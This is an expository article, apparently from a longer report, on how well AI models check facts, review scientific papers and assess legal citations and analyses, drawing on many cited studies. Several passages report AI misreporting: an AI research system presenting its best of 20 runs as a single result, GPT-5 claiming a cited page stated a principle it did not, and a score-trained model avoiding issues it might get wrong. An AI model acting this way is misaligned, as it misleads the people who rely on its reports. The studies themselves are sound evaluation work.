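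Official records support every claim, so the passage scores 100% with full coverage. Most readers will conclude that the mayor's policy reduced burglaries by a quarter. But if burglaries also fell by a quarter in all the neighbouring towns, none of which hired any police, the true claims in the passage give no reason to credit the mayor.

Splitting the passage makes this harder to notice, because the order of the sentences and the missing comparison are what make it misleading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking sentence by sentence only partly handles evidence spread over several paragraphs and broader causal claims.

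A critic could add the implied claim ("the new officers caused the fall in burglaries") to the list and search for evidence on it. But it would first have to guess what readers will infer, and the writer can reply that the passage never mentions a cause. The critic might be more useful if it pointed out that the passage omits the figures for neighbouring towns, which a reader can look up.

### Errors in the answer keys

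Researchers score fact-checking models against labels that people have given to claims, and many of those labels are doubtful. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item asks whether a document supports a statement. Four models checked all the items, and judge models picked out cases where a model had disagreed with the label and given sound-looking reasons. The researchers then examined those 344 cases themselves:

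| What the researchers found | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model disagreed with the label and argued its case well, it was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 52.4% in the first round, and they had to review many cases again.

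Some items were ambiguous because the document left something out, and others because a word had two meanings or a number was rounded. One item depended on outside knowledge. The model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club, which is reasonable for anyone who knows Manchester United's nickname.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items dropped MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, from second to fifth among the nine models compared. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear statements and rebalanced the rest. They also didn't examine items where all four models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any mistake that the models shared with the people who wrote the labels.

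Expert labels can also be unreliable. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on their own subjects, and hid among them 143 test claims, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, which is worse than if they had rejected all of them. Since only 23 were sound, the specialists must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

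The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI checkers, one after another, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes they had made where the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer in 4 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, since no group reviewed them again without AI.

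### How often fact-checkers agree

Even professional fact-checkers often rate the same article differently. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three of them researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. All three chose the same label ("true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell") for 49.3% of the articles, which works out to about 63% agreement between any two of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.38). They agreed less about political articles than about others.

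Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claim, but when they did, they agreed about two-thirds of the time in three comparisons. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, found that only 2,977 of 113,762 claims had been checked by more than one organisation. They cite earlier studies in which two American organisations agreed on 49 of 77 shared checks, and Brazilian ones on 97 of 142. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, with identical ratings for 69.6%.

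Most of these differences are smaller than they look. Lee and colleagues went through the 228 claims with different ratings and found only one real contradiction. Many of the others came from different rating scales or slightly different claims. For example, Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact agreed that their salaries hadn't changed, but chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed only moderately on how deceptive Donald Trump's statements were, but almost completely on whether they were true.

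Everyone in the study by Allen and colleagues chose from the same four labels, so different scales can't explain the disagreement there. Organisations also choose which claims to check and may prefer those they can settle, whereas Facebook's algorithms selected the articles in that study. The evidence suggests that fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on whether a well-defined claim is true, but often disagree about how misleading something is. A model scored on matching one fact-checker's exact rating will therefore lose points for disagreements that professionals also have with each other.

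### What a document cannot settle

Documents can settle when the council closed Harrow Bridge. They can settle only part of a claim about cause, importance or the future:

| Claim | What documents can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed the bridge because of rust | What reason the council gave, and how much rust inspectors found | Whether the council would have closed it anyway to save money |
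| The closure was the worst thing to happen to the town in decades | How many shops and jobs the town lost | How to weigh those losses against a flood or a factory closure |
| A new bridge will bring the shops back | What forecasts exist, and which figures they use | Whether the shops will come back |

Human fact-checkers face the same limit. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three American fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

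The limit is stricter for some of the three kinds of claim than for others. A document that reports a good controlled trial can come close to settling a causal claim, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but there are no such trials of closing a bridge. Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. How much a lost shop matters compared with a flooded house can't be settled by any amount of evidence.

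A search-based checker can easily miss these differences, because people publish opinions and forecasts as readily as dates. If it finds three articles predicting that a new bridge will bring the shops back, it may label the prediction "supported", although the articles show only that other people predicted the same thing.

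## Can a model find the errors in a scientific paper?

A reader can repeat a scientific paper's calculations and check its statements about other papers. But the paper's conclusion may not follow even if every number and citation is right.

Suppose researchers give standing desks to 60 workers in one office, while 60 workers in another office keep their ordinary desks. Six months later, 18 workers in the first office and 27 in the second have back pain. The paper says that standing desks halve back pain and that an earlier trial found the same. A critic could raise several complaints:

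| Complaint | How to check it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 18 is a third less than 27, not half | Arithmetic | Nothing |
| The earlier trial found no difference | Reading the earlier trial | Whether that trial was sound |
| The workers in the second office may be older | Asking the researchers for the workers' ages | How much of the difference age explains |
| The paper doesn't say how many workers dropped out | Reading the paper, then asking the researchers | Whether the missing workers would change the result |
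| Other studies have already answered the question | Searching the literature | Whether this study adds enough to be worth publishing |

The complaint about age is an example of confounding, where another difference between two groups could explain the result. Journals rely on peer review to catch all of these problems. Other researchers read the paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it. Experiments on AI reviewers have mostly tested complaints like the first two, because those have a clear ground truth.

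### Planted errors in 30 preprints

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all of which appeared online after the models' training data ended. An AI model planted four types of error in the papers: false statements about cited papers, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general faults such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Citation errors, for example, ranged from slightly misquoting a value to reversing the cited paper's conclusion.

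Each reviewer system received four copies of every paper, one clean and three with up to four planted errors each. This kept errors fairly rare, as they would be in a real paper. Three judge models decided which of the 357 planted errors the reviews had mentioned.

The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found, for some of the twelve systems. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one gave 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 here. Skepthical is the researchers' own system and has built-in instructions.

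| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 points apart in both fields. The long prompt narrowed the gap, mostly by improving the weaker models. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do. In an early example described in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when researchers asked for a review, but did better when they asked for errors.

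Training on human reviews did not make up for a weak model. One of the other systems, a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field, so it had apparently learned to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

### What running code and reading the cited papers add

Skepthical divides the work among four specialized components. One checks equations with computer algebra, and another writes Python code to check the numbers. A third downloads the cited papers and asks a model whether they support the paper's claims about them. The fourth looks for general faults by having models from different companies read the paper separately and another model merge their reports.

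The results for astrophysics show where these tools helped:

| Reviewer (long prompt or built-in instructions) | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% |

Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7 are the same model, the first with tools and the second without. The tools helped with numbers and mathematics, which a program can check, but made no clear difference elsewhere.

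A model also has to use its tools. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no programs for the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts but never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical has to download cited papers, which probably explains much of its lead on citations.

Skepthical lost that lead in machine learning, where it found 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned much of the machine-learning literature in training. More of those errors were also easy to spot from general knowledge, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. Looking up a source helps most in fields the model learned less about in training.

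Skepthical's overall advantage is less certain. It uses models from three companies and more computation than the single models. With a more concise version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 76.1% in the machine learning papers, results statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's. Tools may still save the reader time, since a comment is quicker to confirm when it includes a calculation or a passage from the cited paper.

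Giving a model more material doesn't always help it find errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models detected fewer errors and gave slightly higher review scores when they were given a paper's figures as well as its text.

### Faults of design and missing information

Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, weak experiments and novelty because these often have no clear ground truth. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tried to include more of them. He worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors involved statistics, causal claims, whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and how far the results apply to other people.

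Models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first version of the task, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as changing it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measurement. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest of the 11 systems caught 30. Litvak also cites a June 2026 study of eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

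Together, the reviews from all 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one, Litvak removed the researchers' statement that they had reported everything they measured, along with the details of their preregistration, a public plan filed before a study starts. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

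A critic can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to notice a deletion it has to know what a paper of this kind should contain and which of the paper's many omissions matter.

Models also had trouble with flaws planted in work from leading journals. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, then added to each article one flaw in method or statistics that suited its field. The best model detected 60.5% of these flaws and the worst 17.0%.

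Some faults may be almost impossible to find from the paper alone. Suppose an AI system runs an experiment 20 times and reports only the best result, as if it were a single run. The paper may be consistent, but the system's records would show the other 19 runs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of hidden faults like this in AI-run research. Half the cases were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Audits based on the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used the workflow records.

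### Planted errors and real ones

A model may find a planted error by noticing clumsy wording, without understanding the science. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,164 contradictions into 257 AI papers. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% fit poorly with the surrounding sentences. The researchers also found that systems detected more contradictions near a paper's main claims than in minor details, which is what a reader would want.

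In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues took papers from a leading machine-learning conference and used models to plant errors that would invalidate a central claim. This gave 713 faulty versions, with some papers used twice. They filtered out edits that were trivial or too easy to find. They then asked models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in its top ten passages 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time.

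Models have had even more trouble finding real errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a 2025 test with 91 errors from 83 published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors or had a precision above 6.1%, which is about one correct complaint in 16. The low precision may partly reflect an incomplete answer key, since a published paper can contain real errors that nobody has confirmed.

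Recall was low partly because the errors in SPOT had already got past the papers' authors and reviewers, who presumably caught many easier ones. Planted errors haven't been screened this way, so tests that use them probably overstate how many real errors a model would find. The models tested on SPOT are also more than a year old. MathArena's search for counterexamples showed that newer models can find real errors in mathematics. Running newer models on SPOT would help show how much of the low recall is due to the age of the models.

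### How many of the complaints are right?

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Even if several comments matched the same error, probably more than 400 were never assessed. Some of those may point to real faults in the original papers, but checking all 512 at ten minutes each would take about 85 hours, or more than a working day per paper.

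Models can claim to find errors in nearly every paper they check. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether about 34,000 published articles contained "clear errors" in the design or application of their methods. He told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. They still answered yes for 58% to 100% of the articles with usable answers, depending on the journal and the model. One model, Gemma 3, said yes at least 97% of the time for every journal, so its answer gives almost no information about a particular article.

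Thelwall checked some of these complaints by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. In 30 articles, he found only two plausible complaints of a serious error, both too complex for him to be sure about.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged at least one in 99.2% of them. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. In one case, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million.

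Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-5 to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and to ignore experimental design. They then had GPT-5 recheck each complaint and discard the false alarms. Thelwall instead asked about research methods, where almost any study has something to criticise, and used older models without a second check.

Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, and their checker found 60% of them. This allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes a published AI paper contains. The checker flagged 4.66 per paper. If 83.2% of those are real, and they make up 60% of the total, then

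mistakes per paper = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

The true number of mistakes is higher if real ones are harder to find than planted ones. Most of the mistakes the checker found were minor, but it flagged a potentially substantive one in about a quarter to a third of the papers, depending on where they had appeared. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker had labelled 62 of those 86 substantive, along with 14 of the other confirmed mistakes. An author who read only the mistakes the checker labelled substantive would have missed 24 that people considered substantive.

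False alarms were also fairly rare among the 30 preprints. For most of the twelve systems, AI models and programs judged less than 10% of the complaints about the clean copies to be false, not counting ambiguous ones. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the strongest systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical had low rates in both fields (2.8% and 4.0%), but its own mathematics checker helped decide which complaints were false.

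Recommendations to revise or reject a paper are harder to score. The four models in Hamroun's study recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original published articles. These articles had already passed review at leading journals, but that doesn't prove they were sound. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence of a problem. One model recommended major changes to 17.5% of the articles and another to all of them, so the recommendation depended heavily on which model wrote the review.

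### Comparisons with human reviewers

None of these results show whether people would do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 papers. A Harvard service had paid the experts well to help authors improve their drafts, and most of the authors who answered a survey had rated the experts' reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the experts' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

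GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 also had the full paper, as a check, the AI review won in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review never won. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing who had written which review, and they also usually preferred the AI's. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won on every measure they could construct and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

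King directs the institute that developed the review service. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the biologist Heng Li (2026) objects that AI models think alike, so one model's preference for another's review is weak evidence. He also doubts that editors can judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers do. The second objection is hard to answer with only ten pairs. The rate of incorrect claims is better evidence, because King and Worthington checked the claims against the papers instead of relying on a general preference.

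*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. In a survey, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. But Li reports that they ranked weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length as the AI's main weaknesses. Authors didn't have to answer the AI's comments. Journals usually require an answer to every point, so authors might be less pleased with a long AI review there.

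Smaller comparisons disagree with each other:

- In a study that King and Worthington cite, ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts were less detailed than the human ones and covered a narrower range of points.
- For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those higher on five of seven criteria.
- In interim results from BMJ journals presented at the Peer Review Congress, AI reviews matched or exceeded human ones on a few measures, including constructiveness.
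- In a study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

### How a review can be better and still miss errors

Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both kinds of study. It won nearly every comparison with King and Worthington's experts, yet with extended thinking it caught only 52 of Litvak's 100 planted errors. The studies used different settings and papers, and their results don't conflict. Suppose a paper has ten serious flaws, and an AI review finds five while a human review finds three. If their other comments are equally good, the AI review is better, but an editor who relies on it will still miss half the flaws.

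Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues tested human reviewers, so their detection rates can't show whether AI is better or worse than people. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers. King and Worthington didn't know how many errors each paper contained, so they couldn't measure what either reviewer missed.

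The tasks differed too. The Harvard service asked reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. Hamroun's models had to choose between acceptance and major revision, and a model can be unreliable at that even if it gives excellent advice on drafts. The choice of model and prompt also changed the share of errors found in the 30 preprints, by more than is needed to explain any disagreement between these studies.

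Judging which papers matter is a separate task from finding errors. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) had GPT-4o review papers from two 2024 finance meetings, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after accounting for the authors' reputations. Its ratings of correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its ratings of originality and significance didn't. The same was true of ratings from the newer GPT-5.

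The three researchers conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. The claim about correctness goes too far, because journals also publish papers with errors, and a model might predict publication partly by recognising careful writing. Publication is also an imperfect measure of importance, but the claim about importance fits the complaints about big-picture judgement at AAAI-26. King and Worthington's AI reviews won on "theory and idea", though commenting usefully on an idea is different from picking the most important of a hundred papers.

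Even if one AI review is better than one human review, three AI reviews may not be better than three human ones. Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much reviewers of the same ICLR submission repeated each other's criticisms. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than others. That doesn't prove AI caused the rise, since the detector may also flag people who raise common criticisms.

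Litvak's results suggest that using models from different companies keeps some of that variety. Combining them raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, while running the same model three times found no additional errors. The combined reviews also contain many more comments, and someone still has to judge which are right.

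## Can a model find what is wrong with a legal analysis?

A legal memo cites sources, as a scientific paper does, but its author also has to apply them to one client's facts and predict what a court would do. A critic can look up the sources but not the prediction, which depends partly on a judge who hasn't seen the case yet.

### Five questions about one memo

Suppose a lawyer sends this memo, which cites an invented case, to an employer whose engineer has just left:

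> You can stop your former engineer from joining a competitor. In *Brandt v. Coyle Instruments*, our state's appeal court held that a two-year non-compete clause is reasonable. Your engineer's clause also lasts two years, so a court will enforce it.

| Question for a critic | How to check it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Does *Brandt* exist? | Look up the citation | Whether the database is complete |
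| Did the court hold that two years is reasonable? | Read the opinion | How far the ruling extends |
| Is *Brandt* still good law? | Search later cases and statutes | Whether later criticism has weakened it |
| Does its rule fit the engineer? | Compare the facts of the two cases | Which differences matter |
| Would a court enforce the clause? | Wait for a judgment | What another judge would have decided |

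The first check takes seconds, but the second takes longer because someone has to read the opinion. Suppose the court upheld the clause against a sales director who had left with the customer list. The memo then misreads the ruling by presenting it as a rule about all employees, although a lawyer could still argue that the court's reasons apply to anyone who knows a company's secrets.

A case is good law if no higher court or legislature has since overturned its rule. Lawyers may find that another court declined to follow *Brandt* without overruling it, and they then have to guess how much weight the case still carries. They also have to judge by analogy whether an engineer's knowledge of designs is enough like a customer list, because they can't look up the answer in any document. If the employer and the engineer settle, nobody will find out what a court would have decided.

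### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 from 2026. These counts include only what courts noticed, so they don't measure the share of filings that contain invented cases.

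Most recent entries in Charlotin's database concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but some concern officials. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case with invented and misrepresented citations, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

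Legal research tools, which search a legal database before they answer, reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier study that found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Both figures describe older products, but Charlotin's database names the legal tools CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé in two April 2026 decisions that penalised lawyers for invented cases.

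Newer versions of ChatGPT haven't steadily become less likely to invent legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about a quarter of theirs. The rate fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

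Models do far worse when they have to recall a particular authority. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) asked 21 models for citations without giving them a database. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave wrong or poorly matching authorities more than 94% of the time. A model that drafts a brief can choose cases it remembers well, which probably explains much of the difference from the ChatGPT results.

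Courts are responding with verification rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. These rules cover the first two questions about the memo, but not whether the case fits the facts.

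### Catching a bad citation

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements by models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The table shows results on the part of this collection they set aside for testing:

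| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8), with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search helped both models find more errors, but it lowered Gemini's precision. One reason is that CourtListener, the free database the agents searched, is incomplete and returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations. Gemini flagged 66% of those as errors, while GPT-5 often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. Even checking whether a case exists therefore depends on access to a good database, which people without a lawyer often lack.

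With search, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, and the planted errors didn't include overruled cases, so the experiment didn't test the third question about the memo.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem, and asked them whether it supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. They caught fewer when Verma changed only the page number: 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

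In one example, a court cited a case for the principle that statements must be read in context, but the substituted page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly stated the principle. It invented support like this in about two-thirds of the page errors it missed, which could easily reassure a lawyer who didn't open the page.

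An ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors without a language model. In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. Telling the models to check the page more strictly helped them catch more errors, but it also led them to flag more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-5's recall rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the share of correct citations it flagged rose from 11.6% to 16.9%.

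A wrong page number is often just a slip, and the case may support the claim on another page. But a misread holding looks the same: the case is real and on the right subject, but it doesn't establish what the writer claims. If the models accept a page about casinos because it comes from the right case, they may also accept *Brandt* as a rule about engineers.

### Grading a whole analysis

A judge model that grades a complete legal analysis has to assess how the law applies to the facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Three models each wrote a judgment in the same case. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the official documents and a correct legal analysis.

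| Author of the judgment | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions. The examiners gave each of the three judgments 0 out of 30 for this, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The examiners noted citations of provisions that don't exist and, in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, a legal problem that the case didn't contain. GPT-4o largely overlooked such weaknesses. Its marks for language were much closer to the examiners', except on the judgment Bielik wrote.

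GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and three answers to one exam question are too few to establish how often a judge model fails. The examiners said the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, but they changed their minds when they read the reasoning closely.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer model judges on German law, where students learn to state a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. The researchers selected 45 solutions to 15 exam-style cases. Each case had one solution by a person, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin, and the person who wrote the case graded it separately.

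The reviewers often disagreed. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. This is normal for German law exams. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The average gap between the highest and lowest grade was 6.47 points.

The main judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave grades that differed from the three reviewers' average grade by a mean of 10.8 points. Its grades correlated with that average at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But an average is steadier than one person's grade, so these numbers don't show whether the model could replace a reviewer.

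To test that, the researchers compared the model with each reviewer in turn. The model passed if it agreed with the other reviewers about as well as that person did, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. Passing against at least half of the reviewers counted as success. On solutions written by people, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed against three of the five reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed against two, and two other models each passed against one at most.

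The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, while the method's inventors recommend 50 to 100. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate is 15% to 95%.

All six judges did worse at grading model-written solutions than human ones. With the case author's grade as the standard, GPT-5.4-mini again passed against three of the five reviewers on human work, but against none on model-written work. This matters because lawyers will often want a critic for a memo that AI has drafted. As with proofs, a matching grade doesn't show that the judge found the same faults.

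### Turning judgments into trees of issues

A correct conclusion can rest on bad legal reasoning, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in a survey of legal tests for AI. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) made parts of the reasoning checkable with a dataset called LEGIT. They used a model to convert 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues, then corrected by hand the 300 trees used for testing.

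In one case, the root of the tree is a family's claim against an insurer for payment after a death. The issue below it is whether the policy covered the death, which depends on whether the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Issues further down are questions of fact, such as whether the person choked or had an existing illness. Each issue comes with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

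A model receives the facts and predicts the court's order, explaining its reasoning. A judge model then checks the explanation against each issue. If *N* is the number of issues below the root, then

score = 5 (if the predicted order is right) + 2 × issues mentioned / *N* + 3 × issues decided correctly / *N*.

Suppose a court considers four issues and refuses to enforce the engineer's clause because two years is too long. One memo discusses only the length of the clause, gets it right and predicts the correct outcome, so it scores 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25. Another discusses all four issues and gets three right, but it treats two years as reasonable and predicts the wrong outcome, so it scores 0 + 2 + 2.25 = 4.25. The second memo might be more useful to a lawyer preparing for trial, but it scores lower because half the points are for the outcome, though the separate marks still show what each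 memo missed.

Two groups of Korean lawyers used the trees to assess 44 answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74. The Gemini judge examined in detail was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts similar but not identical to the court's.

Lee and colleagues also used the score to train a small model. It predicted more orders correctly and made fewer mistakes on the issues it discussed, but it discussed fewer issues. The researchers think it learned to avoid subtle issues it might get wrong. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT similarly cautious.

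### Checklists written by lawyers

For *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote a checklist for each of 850 questions based on Chinese legal practice. The questions cover advising clients, analysing cases and drafting documents. In some, the client leaves out facts or misuses legal terms, as real clients do.

One question concerns a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together and then disagreed over lottery winnings. A judge model gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 without the checklist and 49 with it. The answer reached the right conclusion but left out why the couple divorced, did not consider whether a receipt was invalid because of a serious misunderstanding, and omitted a relevant article of the Civil Code.

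With the experts' lists, a model can check a legal analysis for omissions, but not every model does so reliably. Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.81 for case analysis and 0.86 for advice to clients. GPT-5.1 did equally well on case analysis, but its correlation on advice was only 0.47.

### What a court's decision can settle

LEGIT treats the court's decision as the right answer. This is reasonable in one sense for the employer, because a judgment binds the parties even if legal scholars think it is wrong. But the judgments come from district courts, and a higher court may reverse them. A memo that correctly predicted the reversal would still lose points.

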